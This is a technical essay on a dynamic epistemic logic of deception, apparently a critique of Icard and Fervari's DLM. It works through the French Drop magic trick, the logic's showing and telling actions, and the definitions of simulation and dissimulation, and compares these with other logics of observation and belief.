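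False belief might be enough to describe an ordinary victim of a magic trick, but not a spectator who isn't fooled. A fellow magician may know that the coin has stayed in the left hand even though the pass looks real to her. She has no false belief about the coin, so any misrepresentation must be in what she observes. To represent her this way, the logic must allow observations that can be false and that the observer need not believe.

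### How sight and belief are related

The actual world need not be among an agent's accessible worlds, so observation atoms can have any values at the actual world and any other values at the accessible worlds, as long as Obs holds at each world. An agent's observations therefore imply almost nothing about her beliefs, and vice versa.

| Principle | Status in DLM | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| o_b h → ¬o_b ¬h | Always true | |
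| o_b h → h | Sometimes true | A tails-up coin appears to be heads up |
| o_b h → B_b h | Sometimes true | She is daydreaming with a heads-up coin in view |
| o_b h → B_b o_b h | Sometimes true | She is daydreaming, as above |
| B_b o_b h → o_b h | Sometimes true | She thinks she is watching a heads-up coin, but her eyes are on the performer's face |
| B_b o_b h → B_b h | Sometimes true | She knows that what she observes is an illusion |

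A model with two worlds is enough to represent the daydreamer. At w, the coin is heads up and she observes that it is. At v, the coin is tails up and she observes nothing. Both worlds are accessible to her from either one. So at w, o_b h is true, but she does not believe that the coin is heads up or that she observes this.

One world is enough to model the person who knows about the illusion. In that world, the coin is tails up and o_b h is true, and the world is accessible from itself. She believes that she observes heads and that the coin is tails up, and both beliefs are correct.

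Icard and Fervari discuss two of these principles in detail. They reject o_b h → B_b o_b h because it would rule out simple seeing, since an agent would believe she was observing everything she observed. Rejecting it makes DLM's agents psychologically odd, because they are aware of everything they believe and do not believe, yet can fail to notice what they observe. That seems right for daydreamers, but it fits poorly with the idealised agent that the rest of the logic assumes.

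They also reject the converse, B_b o_b h → o_b h, according to which an agent is never wrong when she believes that she observes something. They argue that if this principle were valid, nobody could ever be misdirected, but their own French Drop is a counterexample to that claim. After the fake pass, the spectator observes that the coin is in the right hand and believes that she observes this, so her belief about her own observation is correct. Her mistake is about the coin, so the principle that has to fail is o_b r → r. There are still good grounds for rejecting the converse. For example, a spectator may think she was watching the coin when she was looking at the performer's face.

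### Epistemic observation

To represent the other half of Dretske's distinction, Icard and Fervari define epistemic observation, written with a capital O:

```
O_b p  :=  o_b p ∧ B_b o_b p
```

An agent epistemically observes that p when she observes that p and believes that she does. The daydreamer observes that p without believing that she does, while the spectator watching the performer's face believes that she observes that p when she does not.

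An agent cannot detect the difference between observing p and epistemically observing it. In DLM, whoever believes something also believes that she believes it, so believing that she observes p (B_b o_b p) is equivalent to believing that she epistemically observes it (B_b O_b p). She can hold both beliefs without observing p at all.

The definitions match Dretske's distinction only loosely. Simple seeing is a relation to a thing. The woman at the window sees a parrot, and if the parrot is her neighbour's pet, she sees her neighbour's pet. But the operator in o_b p applies to a proposition, so "observes that p" has the grammar of epistemic seeing, and DLM has no names for objects with which to say that someone sees the coin.

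The distinction between observing and believing matters most when an observation is false. Icard and Fervari describe simple seeing as a causal process in which light from an object reaches the eyes. In their example, someone sees an entity in the water without forming any belief that it is a fish. If the entity is really a log, the agent sees a log, whatever she takes it to be, and nothing in the causal account so far makes this an observation that there is a fish. Simple seeing cannot be false, because it does not represent anything as being the case, though it can fail to occur.

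Epistemic observation has a different problem. Seeing that p implies that p is true and, on Dretske's account, also involves believing that p, but O_b p implies neither. The person who knows about the illusion counts as epistemically observing that the coin is heads up, even though it is tails up and she believes that it is tails up. The belief in the definition is about her own observation, so it captures her awareness that she is observing something, but not the recognition of a fact that Icard and Fervari describe informally. This gap does not appear in their French Drop example, because the duped spectator believes both that she observes the coin in the right hand and that it is there.

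They also define a strong epistemic observation, but it too can be of something false. The definition adds the condition that another agent could truthfully tell b that p, or genuinely show her, and that b would then believe it. Truthful telling in DLM requires only that the speaker believe what she says, and it always convinces the addressee of a basic proposition, so the condition holds whenever another agent believes that p. Two spectators fooled by the same fake pass therefore both strongly epistemically observe that the coin is in the right hand.

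Icard and Fervari could answer most of these objections by reading o_b p as "it looks to b as if p". How things look can be false, and people need not believe it, so the missing rules are no longer a puzzle. A look also has a proposition as its content: it can look as if the coin has changed hands when there is no coin in the right hand to see. Obs becomes natural too, since a coin can hardly look heads up and not heads up at the same time. (Some illusions may be exceptions. After someone has stared at a waterfall, the rocks beside it can seem to move and yet stay where they are.)

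This is probably the best interpretation of the atoms, but DLM would then no longer be a formal version of Dretske's pair, because an appearance is neither the simple seeing of an object nor the recognition of a fact. It is also less clear that the atoms apply to the daydreamer, because a parrot can be in her field of view without it looking to her as if a parrot is flying past. O_b p would mean that it looks to b as if p and that she believes it looks that way, which is still not seeing that p. The formula p ∧ o_b p ∧ B_b p would be closer, but it leaves out the connection between the look and the belief, since it is also true of someone who ignores what she sees and believes p because a friend told her.

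### Seeing whether something is true

An older family of logics starts from the idea that an agent sees whether a proposition is true. *A poor man's epistemic logic based on propositional assignment and higher-order observation* (Herzig, Lorini and Maffre, 2015) bases a dynamic epistemic logic on this idea. It generalises earlier systems by van der Hoek, Wooldridge and colleagues, in which it was common knowledge who could observe what.

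Cooper, Herzig and colleagues (2016), in *A Simple Account of Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning*, give a compact version. The atom S_b h means that b sees whether h is true. A world is a set of atoms, namely the ones that are true there, and the model has no separate accessibility relation. Two worlds are indistinguishable to b if every atom that she sees at the first has the same value at the second. She knows whatever is true at all the worlds she cannot distinguish from the actual one. For a basic proposition this comes to:

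```
K_b h    ↔   h ∧ S_b h
K_b ¬h   ↔   ¬h ∧ S_b h
```

Suppose that the coin is tails up and a performer wants b to see heads. The logic allows only two cases. If S_b h is true, the coin is tails up in every world that b cannot distinguish from the actual one, so she knows that it is tails up. If S_b h is false, she does not see the coin, and as far as she knows it could be either way up. The formula S_b ¬h is not well formed, and it would not help if it were, since seeing whether the coin is not heads up is the same as seeing whether it is. The performer cannot make K_b h true either, because K_b h implies h, and h is false.

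| What b sees when the coin is tails up | "Sees whether" logics | DLM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ¬S_b h | ¬o_b h ∧ ¬o_b ¬h |
| Tails | S_b h | o_b ¬h |
| Heads | No formula | o_b h |

DLM can also express accurate sight as (h ∧ o_b h) ∨ (¬h ∧ o_b ¬h), which is true exactly when b observes the coin as it is. The reverse translation is impossible, because S_b h means only that b has access to the fact, and what she sees then depends on the actual state of the coin.

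The older logics are richer in another respect, because their atoms can be nested. For example, S_b S_a h means that b sees whether a sees whether h is true. But Herzig and Maffre, in *How to share knowledge by gossiping*, require that every agent always sees whether she sees something. This guarantees that agents know what they know and what they do not know, and it means that nobody in these logics can have the coin in plain view without being aware of it, as DLM's daydreamer does.

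Deriving all knowledge from sight also makes the start of a magic trick hard to describe. In Icard and Fervari's account of the French Drop, the performer begins by saying that the coin is in one of her hands, and the audience does not know which. In Cooper and colleagues' logic, anyone who knows that l or r is true knows which one, because they can only have found out by looking. Herzig (2015), in *Knowledge and action*, illustrates the same limitation with the muddy children puzzle, in which each child can see every forehead but her own. The logic can describe the situation at first, but not after the children's father announces that at least one of them is muddy.

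Herzig's remedy adds the set of worlds that public announcements have not ruled out. An agent then knows whatever is true at all the worlds in this set that she cannot distinguish from the actual one. Charrier, Herzig and colleagues developed this approach in *Building Epistemic Logic from Observations and Public Announcements* (2016). The approach can represent the audience's uncertainty about the two hands, but what agents see is still always accurate. The announcements, like Plaza's, must be true, so they cannot mislead anyone either.

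These restrictions have a practical benefit. In Cooper and colleagues' system, every statement about knowledge reduces to a statement about atoms, so they can give an ordinary planning program the problem of who should tell what to whom. Planning with unrestricted action models is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can determine in every case whether a plan exists. The assumption that sight is accurate also suits many applications, and researchers in other fields make it too. In *What you get is what you see* (2019), a paper on planning, an agent who sees a variable knows its value. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes on monitoring software as it runs, gives each agent access to some of the basic propositions and hides the rest.

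In his 2015 talk, Herzig listed the move from knowledge to belief as future work. *Towards Epistemic-Doxastic Planning with Observation and Revision* (Engesser, Herzig and Perrotin, 2024) makes that move and applies it to the Sally-Anne test, a psychological test of whether children understand false beliefs. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. While Sally watches, she knows where the marble is. Once she leaves, her belief is still true, but only by luck, since she would not notice a change. Her belief becomes false when Anne moves the marble.

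Sally's mistake is like that of the addressee who did not notice the performer turn the coin over. In Engesser and colleagues' system, observations are always reliable, and an agent cannot acquire a new belief about something without observing it. A false belief must therefore either have been there from the start or have gone out of date. By contrast, the spectator at a French Drop sees the coin in the left hand, keeps watching, and comes to believe that it is in the right hand, although it has not moved.

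## Showing something false: the action model and the French Drop

To fool a spectator who keeps watching the coin, a performer has to change what the spectator seems to see. DLM has two actions for this, show- for bogus showing and show+ for genuine showing. Like the telling actions, both are action models with two events, but their events have postconditions that change what agents observe and, in some cases, the coin.

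An agent can tell someone any formula, including one about beliefs, but she can show only literals (basic propositions and their negations), because DLM has no observation atoms for anything else. She can show several literals at once, for instance that the coin is in her right hand and not in her left.

### Bogus showing

Let ℓ be the literal that the performer a shows to the addressee b, and let ¬ℓ be its opposite. The two events of show- are:

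| | Event e, which really happens | Event f, which b takes to be happening |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | ℓ is false and a observes that it is false (¬ℓ ∧ o_a ¬ℓ) | b does not observe that ℓ is false (¬o_b ¬ℓ) |
| Effect on the facts | None, so ℓ stays false | ℓ becomes true |
| Effect on what a observes | None | a observes ℓ |
| Effect on what b observes | b observes ℓ | b observes ℓ |

When an event makes someone observe ℓ, it also makes the atom for observing ¬ℓ false, so the axiom Obs still holds. Whichever event happens, the addressee thinks it is f, while the performer can tell the two events apart. If the performer shows several literals, the table applies to each.

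Icard and Fervari's printed definition differs from this table in two places. One is the precondition of e:

```
printed formula:      for every ¬ℓ that a shows,    ℓ ∧ o_a ¬ℓ
their description:    for every ℓ that a shows,    ¬ℓ ∧ o_a ¬ℓ
```

In the printed formula, the performer shows ¬ℓ, which is false, and also observes ¬ℓ herself. Under this formula, she could fake a pass only if the pass looked real to her too. In their prose, however, Icard and Fervari describe a performer who observes that what she shows is false. Their French Drop requires this, so the calculations here follow the prose.

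The other difference is that the printed definition gives the performer an arrow from f to e but none from e to f. They write in the prose that no arrow links the two events, and a one-way arrow would break their rule that the relations in an action model are Euclidean. It would also have the odd result that, after the fake pass in the French Drop, the spectator would believe that the coin is in the right hand without believing that the magician thinks so. The table omits the arrow.

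Telling and showing change the addressee's beliefs in different ways. A lie that the coin is heads up leaves the coin unchanged in every world and removes the addressee's links to the worlds where it is tails up. In a bogus showing of heads, she keeps her links to those worlds, but event f turns the coin over in them. The real coin stays as it was, and she mistakenly believes that f has occurred.

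The difference appears when the addressee already has an opinion. Suppose the coin is tails up and the performer wants her to believe it is heads up.

| The addressee beforehand | After tell- of heads | After show- of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Has no opinion about the coin or about what the performer believes, and does not think she sees it | Believes heads | Believes heads |
| Believes tails because a friend told her, and does not think she sees it | Empty belief state | Believes heads |
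| Believes tails because she thinks she sees it | Empty belief state | Empty belief state |

In the second row, heads is false at every world accessible to her, so a lie leaves her with none. A bogus showing changes the coin at those worlds, so she changes her mind. In the third row, a bogus showing doesn't change her mind, because f cannot happen at a world where she observes tails.

### Genuine showing

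In show+, event e requires that ℓ is true and that the performer observes it (ℓ ∧ o_a ℓ). Event f requires only that the performer does not observe the opposite (¬o_a ¬ℓ). Both events make ℓ true, though in e it already was, and make the addressee observe it. Neither changes what the performer observes. As in telling, the addressee takes f to be happening, and the performer's arrows link every event to every event.

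Event f could change the coin here too, but usually no change is needed. If the addressee believes that the performer sees the coin as it is, then at all her accessible worlds where ℓ is false, the performer observes that it is false. Event f cannot happen at those worlds, so a genuine showing eliminates them, just as an honest announcement that the performer sees ℓ would.

The precondition of f concerns the performer's observations in show+ and the addressee's in show-. This difference matters when the magician reveals the trick.

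### The fake pass

Icard and Fervari model the French Drop with two basic propositions, l (coin on the left) and r (coin on the right). The magician is the performer a, and a single spectator b stands for the audience. The starting model has three worlds, with the coin in the left hand, the right hand, or neither. The third world is included so that the spectator need not believe the magician's patter that the coin is in one of the hands.

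| World | Coin | What a observes | Accessible to a | Accessible to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w, actual | Left hand | l and ¬r | w | w, v, u |
| v | Right hand | r and ¬l | v | w, v, u |
| u | Neither hand | ¬l and ¬r | u | w, v, u |

The spectator observes nothing about the coin at any of these worlds. The magician believes it is in her left hand. The spectator has no opinion, though she correctly believes that the magician can see where it is.

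The fake pass is show- of r and ¬l. Event e requires both literals to be false and the magician to observe this. These conditions hold together only at w. Event f requires the spectator not to observe ¬r or l, and this condition holds at all three worlds. The new model therefore has the four worlds (w,e), (w,f), (v,f) and (u,f).

At (w,e), the coin is still in the left hand and the magician still observes it there, but the spectator now observes it in the right hand. At the other three worlds, f has put the coin in the right hand, and both of them observe it there. This is a real transfer if the coin was in the left hand. If it was in neither hand, f makes a coin appear, which the spectator of a French Drop would not normally suppose.

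The three worlds with f now agree on all facts, observations and beliefs, so one world, y, can stand for all of them. With x as the new name for (w,e), the model after the fake pass is:

| World | Coin | What a observes | What b observes | Accessible to a | Accessible to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, actual | Left hand | l and ¬r | r and ¬l | x | y |
| y | Right hand | r and ¬l | r and ¬l | y | y |

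At x, the spectator believes that the coin is in the right hand, that she observes it there, and that the magician observes it there too. Of these beliefs, only the one about her own observation is correct. The magician still believes that the coin is in her left hand, and correctly believes that the spectator has been fooled.

This covers only the pretended transfer. The magician also hides the coin by palming it in her left hand, which Icard and Fervari treat separately as dissimulation.

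### The reveal

The magician then opens her hands to reveal the coin. Icard and Fervari model this as show+ of l and ¬r. They write that the spectator now observes the coin in the left hand and that her beliefs are also correct. The spectator's observations are correct, but the action eliminates her beliefs.

Event e can happen at x, where the coin is in the left hand and the magician observes it there. Event f requires the magician to observe neither ¬l nor r. At y she observes both, so f cannot happen there. The new model contains only (x,e) and (x,f).

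The only world accessible to the spectator from x was y, and she takes f to be happening. The only world that could be accessible to her from (x,e) is therefore (y,f), which does not exist, so she is in the empty belief state. She believes l only because she believes everything, including that the coin is still in the right hand. The magician, who has kept her own accessible worlds, believes that the spectator believes everything.

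Icard and Fervari sum up the whole trick in one formula, which is true at w:

```
l ∧ o_a l ∧ o_a ¬r ∧ ¬o_a r ∧ ¬o_b r
∧ ⟨show-(r ∧ ¬l)⟩ ( o_a l ∧ o_a ¬r ∧ o_b r ∧ o_b ¬l
                    ∧ ⟨show+(l ∧ ¬r)⟩ ( o_b l ∧ o_b ¬r ) )
```

The problem is easy to miss because the formula is only about observations, and the postconditions of e set those correctly whatever happens to the spectator's beliefs. Icard and Fervari also take the diamonds to mean that the magician acts intentionally. But a diamond adds only that the precondition of e holds, which here means that she sees where the coin really is.

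The reduction axioms show how general the problem is. For a single literal ℓ:

```
    [show+(ℓ),e] B_b ⊥
↔   (ℓ ∧ o_a ℓ) → B_b [show+(ℓ),f] ⊥
↔   (ℓ ∧ o_a ℓ) → B_b o_a ¬ℓ
```

The last step uses the fact that a contradiction can hold after f only if f cannot happen. When the performer can genuinely show ℓ, doing so empties the addressee's beliefs exactly when the addressee was already sure that the performer observes the opposite. A bogus showing of the opposite always makes the addressee sure of this, because event f makes the performer observe whatever she is showing. So in DLM, nobody can undo a bogus showing by genuinely showing the opposite, just as nobody can undo a lie by confessing. In one version of their paper, Icard and Fervari say that their four action types preserve the usual properties of belief, including consistency, but the reveal in their own example is a counterexample.

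### Repairing the reveal

Two changes to event f are enough to repair show+. The precondition of f becomes ⊤, so it can happen anywhere, and f now makes both the performer and the addressee observe ℓ.

With these changes, f can happen at y, where it puts the coin in the left hand and makes both agents observe it there. The only world now accessible to the spectator from (x,e) is (y,f), so she believes that the coin is in the left hand and that both she and the magician see it there. She should have these beliefs in this model, and she no longer has them merely because she believes everything.

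| Stage | Coin | What a observes and believes | What b observes | What b believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Left | Left | Nothing | No opinion |
| After the fake pass | Left | Left | Right | Right |
| After the reveal, as published | Left | Left | Left | Everything |
| After the repaired reveal | Left | Left | Left | Left |

Both changes are necessary. If f could happen anywhere but did not change the magician's observations, the spectator would believe that the coin is in the left hand and that the magician sees it in the right. With both changes, the axioms reduce [show+(ℓ),e] B_b ⊥ to (ℓ ∧ o_a ℓ) → B_b ⊥, so a genuine showing never makes consistent beliefs inconsistent.

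The repair gives the spectator the right belief about where the coin is, but at the only world she considers possible, the coin went to the right hand during the fake pass and came back during the reveal. A real spectator is more likely to conclude that it never left. DLM cannot distinguish these two spectators because no formula in it describes what was true earlier. An epistemic logic with operators for the past could distinguish them.

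Chow changes the update instead of the action model, adding a step in which the agent either ignores a conflicting message or accepts its negation. Either policy would keep the spectator's belief state from becoming empty at the reveal, but she would still believe the coin is in the right hand while seeing it in the left.

### Showing always convinces

The reduction axioms also show what a bogus showing does to belief in general. The calculation for a basic proposition ℓ, with pre(e) and pre(f) for the preconditions of the two events of show-, is:

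```
    [show-(ℓ),e] B_b ℓ
↔   pre(e) → B_b [show-(ℓ),f] ℓ      (b takes f to be happening)
↔   pre(e) → B_b (pre(f) → ⊤)        (f makes ℓ true)
↔   pre(e) → B_b ⊤
↔   ⊤
```

If ℓ is a negation, the calculation takes one more step and gives the same result. The last line is true everywhere, so whenever the performer can carry out a bogus showing of ℓ, the addressee believes ℓ afterwards, whatever she believed before. She also observes ℓ and believes that she does.

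Icard and Fervari single out a closely related principle as reflecting the spirit of DLM. Under this principle, if the performer observes that p is false and believes that she observes this, then after she shows p untruthfully, the addressee observes p and believes herself to be observing it. The principle is valid, but its "if" clause is unnecessary, because the postconditions guarantee the result whether or not the performer is aware of what she observes.

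A guarantee this strong has to include failures, and it does so through the empty belief state. Excluding that state gives a more informative test:

```
⟨show-(ℓ),e⟩ (B_b ℓ ∧ ¬B_b ⊥)   ↔   pre(e) ∧ ¬B_b o_b ¬ℓ
```

The trick works and leaves the addressee with consistent beliefs exactly when the performer can carry it out and the addressee does not already believe that she observes the opposite.

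This is awkward for the French Drop, because magicians often let the audience see the coin in the left hand before pretending to take it with the right. Suppose the spectator observes l at the start and believes that she observes it. Event f of the fake pass requires her not to observe l, so it cannot happen at any world accessible to her, and after the fake pass she believes everything. Icard and Fervari's starting model avoids this because the spectator observes nothing about the coin before the pass.

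The solution for the reveal also works here. If the precondition of f in show- is ⊤, f can happen at worlds where the spectator observes the coin in the left hand, and its postconditions already replace that observation with the new one. She sees the coin in the left hand, seems to see it pass to the right, and believes that it has.

### Seeing the illusion without being fooled

A bogus showing convinces every spectator, even one who starts with the correct belief. Suppose a fellow magician in the audience correctly believes that the coin is in the left hand, so only w is accessible to her. Under show-, event f moves the coin at w, and she ends up believing that it is in the right hand, just like everyone else. DLM's observation atoms allow for a spectator who sees an illusion and isn't fooled, but none of its four action types can produce such a spectator.

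The full language of DLM contains an action that can show something false. It has a single event, with the precondition ⊤, and both agents know that it is happening. Its postconditions make o_b r and o_b ¬l true, make o_b ¬r and o_b l false, and leave everything else unchanged.

Applied to w alone, this event produces a model with one world, in which the coin is in the left hand and the fellow magician observes it in the right. The world is accessible to her from itself, so she believes that the coin is in the left hand and that she observes it in the right. All her beliefs are true, and only her observation misrepresents the coin.

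The reduction axioms confirm that the event has no effect on her opinion about the coin:

```
    [e] B_b r
↔   B_b [e] r      (b knows that e is happening)
↔   B_b r          (e leaves the coin alone)
```

The precondition has to be ⊤ for this to work. If the event required the coin not to be in the right hand, everyone who knew the event was happening would learn that the coin was not there, even spectators who didn't know how the trick was done.

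An ordinary spectator with three accessible worlds would also keep an open mind after this event, which is less realistic, since people generally trust their eyes. Adding that trust to the starting model, as the belief that if she observes the coin in the right hand, it is there, would not be enough, because the belief does not survive the event. The event makes her observe r at all her accessible worlds but leaves the coin where it was, so at w and u she now observes r although r is false. In van Ditmarsch's logic of lying, a listener's initial beliefs can include trust in the speaker's information. Here the spectator's trust in her eyes has to be part of the action, and event f of show- supplies it by moving the coin.

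Adding a second event would let the model represent a daydreaming spectator, who thinks that nothing is happening while the first event changes what she observes. Her accessible worlds stay as they were, so she observes the coin in the right hand without believing anything new, even about her own observation.

### Surprise

The French Drop ends in surprise, which Icard and Fervari also want DLM to capture. They draw on work by Emiliano Lorini and Cristiano Castelfranchi that distinguishes surprise at a mismatch from astonishment. Before the reveal, the spectator epistemically observes that the coin is in the right hand and not in the left. Afterwards she epistemically observes the reverse, and Icard and Fervari identify her surprise with this reversal. They add that the spectator would have been astonished instead if the magician had opened her hand to show a banknote.

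Under the published definitions, half of this account is vacuous. Epistemic observation includes believing that one observes something, and after the reveal the spectator believes that only because she believes everything. The repaired reveal fixes this part, but a more basic problem remains. Suppose the magician really passes the coin to her right hand and then, in full view, passes it back. The spectator's epistemic observations reverse in the same way, but nobody is surprised. A reversal is surprising only if the spectator did not expect it, and in the repaired reveal she thinks the coin has just moved back, which would explain everything she sees.

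### Felt impossibility

Smith, Dignum and Sonenberg (2016), in *The Construction of Impossibility*, give expectation a central role. They ask why a magic trick seems impossible when most mistakes of perception do not. People often misperceive things and dismiss the resulting oddities because they know their senses are fallible, so a magician has to keep the audience from dismissing the trick in the same way.

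Their definition compares two states that cannot both hold. The spectator S believes ψ about the present situation because she perceives it, and she expects Φ because of what she remembers:

```
impossible(S, ψ)  =  believes(S, ψ)  &  expects(S, Φ)  &  ψ = ¬Φ
```

The spectator expects Φ because she believes, from memory, that the situation began in one state and that certain actions followed which normally lead to Φ. Smith and colleagues therefore describe a trick as two parallel sequences. The effect sequence is what the spectator believes happened, and the method sequence is what the magician knows happened.

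Each real event gives the spectator evidence for the false sequence, so she does not notice that it differs from the real one. This evidence comes in four strengths. With *similarity*, the weakest, a closer look would expose the difference. With *perceptual equivalence*, a closer look would not expose it, but turning over a card or opening a hand would. With *structural equivalence*, only a comparison with the remembered past would expose it. With *congruence*, there is no difference to expose.

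The example is Martin Gardner's trick Turnabout. Ten coins form a triangle pointing at the spectator. The magician covers them with a sheet of paper, slides it back briefly to show the top two rows, covers the coins again and rotates the paper half a turn. When the magician removes the paper, the triangle points the other way. Only three coins have moved. Two slid forward under the paper when the magician covered the triangle the second time, and the third moved with the paper as it turned.

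These secret movements are only similar to the innocent ones, and a coin may even be briefly visible as the paper turns, but they happen quickly, when nothing seems strange. The covered coins are perceptually equivalent to an undisturbed triangle. By the end, when the spectator looks hardest, the evidence is structurally equivalent, which is the strongest kind. She can pick up every coin and find nothing wrong, unless she remembers a scratch on one of them and where that coin was.

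Smith and colleagues do not analyse the French Drop, but their scheme fits it well:

| Moment | What the spectator believes | What the magician knows | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is on display | It is in the left hand | It is in the left hand | Congruence |
| The pass | It moves to the right hand | It stays in the left hand | Similarity |
| Both hands are closed | It is in the right hand | It is in the left hand | Perceptual equivalence |
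| The left hand opens | It is in the left hand, which she expected to be empty | It is in the left hand | Congruence |

The third row raises a doubt about DLM's description of the trick. DLM represents the spectator as observing that the coin is in the right hand, but she cannot see the coin while both hands are closed. She may have seen what looked like a transfer, and from that she infers that the coin is now in the right hand. Smith and colleagues note that magicians exploit how easily people confuse seeing with inferring. In one of their examples, a banknote goes into an envelope, the envelope burns, and spectators rarely realise that they never saw the note burn.

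Genuine perceptual illusions suit the observation atoms better, because they persist even when the viewer knows about them. Smith and colleagues mention the vanishing ball trick as one that exploits hard-wired properties of vision. They leave such illusions out of their account because a spectator can't correct them by thinking or looking harder, whereas a spectator can check all four of their evidence relationships that way. Their analysis therefore doesn't cover the fellow magician of the one-event model.

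They write their formulas in the notation of propositional dynamic logic, which computer scientists developed for reasoning about programs, but deliberately do not define the logic in full. They also assume that the spectator accurately remembers what she attended to. Their formulas describe a trick carefully but do not provide a system for proving that a trick works.

Part of their idea does carry over to DLM's language. Suppose that after the fake pass the magician simply opens her left hand, so that the spectator observes whatever is there. This takes two events. In one, the coin is in the left hand and the spectator observes that it is. In the other, it is not there and she observes that it is not. Neither event moves the coin, and the spectator leaves both open. At the actual world x, only the first can happen, while at y, the one world accessible to her, only the second can. The result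 is:

```
o_b l ∧ B_b o_b ¬l
```

The formula describes the instant before the spectator takes in what is in front of her, when she observes the coin in the left hand but still believes that she is observing an empty hand. If the magician had openly passed the coin back, she would have expected to see it there and the formula would be false. The formula therefore distinguishes the trick from the harmless transfer, while Icard and Fervari's account of surprise covers both.

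A language with only ordinary belief cannot describe this clash as neatly. If the spectator believed l because she sees it and ¬l because she remembers the pass, her belief state would be empty, and she would believe every other falsehood too. The observation atom confines the conflict to the coin. However, the formula is also true of someone who has not been paying attention and never notices the coin. To find the trick impossible, the spectator has to recognise what she sees and still be unable to give up what she remembers. Smith and colleagues need two separate attitudes, belief and expectation, to describe this.

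## Simulation and dissimulation: presenting the false and hiding the true

The action show- represents the fake pass in the French Drop but not the palming that hides the coin. Icard and Fervari call the first simulation and the second dissimulation, and argue that whoever simulates something false also dissimulates the truth. They state this as a theorem of DLM, but it does not follow from their definitions.

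### Six ways to deceive

The distinction comes from J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley, who looked for a general theory of deception in examples from war, nature, sport and stage magic. They divide deception into hiding the real and showing the false, and each of these into three types.

| | Kind | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | Masking | The thing blends into its surroundings or becomes invisible | A polar bear's coat against snow |
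| | Repackaging | The thing looks like something else | An armed ship disguised as a small freighter |
| | Dazzling | People know the thing is there but cannot pin it down | An army on the move that sends orders to five armies, four of them fictitious |
| Showing | Mimicking | Something copies features of a real thing | A hunter's duck call |
| | Inventing | Someone creates a new, false thing | The fictitious British officer whose body washed up in wartime Spain with misleading papers |
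| | Decoying | A false alternative draws attention away | A bird that feigns a broken wing to lead a predator from her nest |

Whether something counts as hiding or showing can depend on its purpose. An insect that looks like a stick so that birds ignore it is repackaging itself, while a mantis that looks like a stick to lure its prey is mimicking. The observer sees a stick either way. DLM describes what the observer sees and believes but has no symbols for purposes, so it cannot represent the difference.

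Dazzling is also hard to express with DLM's four action types, because it works by adding possibilities. In telling and showing, the addressee takes a single event f to be happening, so the number of worlds accessible to her never increases. A general action model could represent the five armies with five events that the enemy cannot tell apart.

Bell and Whaley think that showing the false always involves hiding the true, because a false picture covers up the real one, whereas hiding rarely involves showing anything false. Any formal account of showing and hiding should reproduce this asymmetry.

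Hiding also differs from withholding. A magician who closes her fingers around a coin acts to keep the audience from seeing it, while one who notices that a spectator has the wrong idea and says nothing is only withholding. Icard and Fervari accept this distinction and classify palming as hiding, since the hand is a physical obstacle between the coin and the audience. But they say their formula for dissimulation covers deception in which no action takes place, which is withholding rather than hiding. They still credit DLM with separating the two.

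### The two formulas

Icard and Fervari define simulation and dissimulation with one verbal and one visual alternative each. Here p is a basic proposition, a the performer and b the addressee:

```
Sim_a ¬p  :=  ( B_a p ∧ ⟨tell-(¬p)⟩ B_b ¬p )
            ∨ ( o_a p ∧ ⟨show-(¬p)⟩ o_b ¬p )

Dis_a p   :=  ( B_a p ∧ B_b ¬p ∧ ¬⟨tell+(p)⟩ B_b ¬p )
            ∨ ( o_a p ∧ o_b ¬p ∧ ¬⟨show+(p)⟩ o_b ¬p )
```

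In verbal simulation, a believes p and can untruthfully tell b that p is false, after which b believes that p is false. In visual simulation, a observes p and can make b observe the opposite by a bogus showing.

In verbal dissimulation, a believes p, b believes ¬p, and a cannot truthfully tell b that p and still leave her believing ¬p. The visual version replaces believing with observing and truthful telling with genuine showing. Icard and Fervari read the last condition in each definition as meaning that b's mistake does not come from the truthful telling or genuine showing.

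They then connect the two notions in a proposition with two parts:

```
verbal:   ⟨tell-(¬p)⟩ B_b ¬p  →  ¬⟨tell+(p)⟩ ( ¬B_b ⊥ ∧ B_b ¬p )
visual:   ⟨show-(¬p)⟩ o_b ¬p  →  ¬⟨show+(p)⟩ o_b ¬p
```

The first part means that if a can successfully lie that p is false, then she cannot truthfully say that p is true and leave b with consistent beliefs that include ¬p. The second means that if a can make b observe ¬p by a bogus showing, she cannot do so by genuinely showing p. From this proposition Icard and Fervari derive a corollary, which is meant to establish that simulation implies dissimulation:

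```
( Sim_a ¬p ∧ B_b ¬p ∧ o_b ¬p )  →  Dis_a p
```

### Simulating without doing anything

A diamond formula does not mean that anyone has performed the action. This would matter less if the result were hard to achieve, but in DLM a lie about a basic proposition and a bogus showing always succeed, even if they empty the addressee's belief state. The only conditions left in the definition of simulation are therefore the preconditions:

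```
⟨tell-(¬p)⟩ B_b ¬p   ↔   B_a p
⟨show-(¬p)⟩ o_b ¬p   ↔   p ∧ o_a p

Sim_a ¬p             ↔   B_a p ∨ ( p ∧ o_a p )
```

So agent a simulates ¬p if and only if she believes p, or p is true and she observes it. Every honest witness meets this condition. If someone sees that a coin is heads up and truthfully says so, then while she is speaking she counts as simulating that it is tails up. In the French Drop, the magician counts as simulating that the coin is not in her left hand at three points: before she moves, after the fake pass, and when she opens her hand to reveal the coin.

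The first half of the reduced formula does not even require p to be true. If agent a wrongly believes that the coin is heads up, she counts as simulating that it is tails up, although it really is tails up. The second half applies to a daydreamer who has the coin in view but may have no idea what she is supposedly misrepresenting.

The formula would be narrower if b's beliefs had to stay consistent. Verbal simulation would then also require that b considers it possible that p is false and that a believes it to be false. Visual simulation would require that b is not already sure that she observes p. These are sensible conditions on an opportunity to deceive someone, but a person can have that opportunity without deceiving anyone.

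### Dissimulation without a hider

The last clause of visual dissimulation has the opposite defect, because it excludes nothing. A genuine showing of p always makes b observe p and stop observing ¬p. She therefore cannot observe ¬p afterwards, and the clause denying that she does is true in every situation. Visual dissimulation reduces to:

```
o_a p ∧ o_b ¬p
```

This is a difference between what two people observe, and neither has to cause it or know about it. It is also symmetrical if the definition applies to negated propositions, because b then dissimulates ¬p from a whenever a dissimulates p from b. After the fake pass, the magician observes the coin in her left hand and the spectator observes that it is not there. By this definition, the magician is hiding the coin's presence from the spectator, and the spectator is hiding its absence from the magician.

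The proposition p does not have to be true either. Suppose the coin is tails up and b sees it correctly, but an illusion makes it look heads up to a. Then a counts as dissimulating heads from b.

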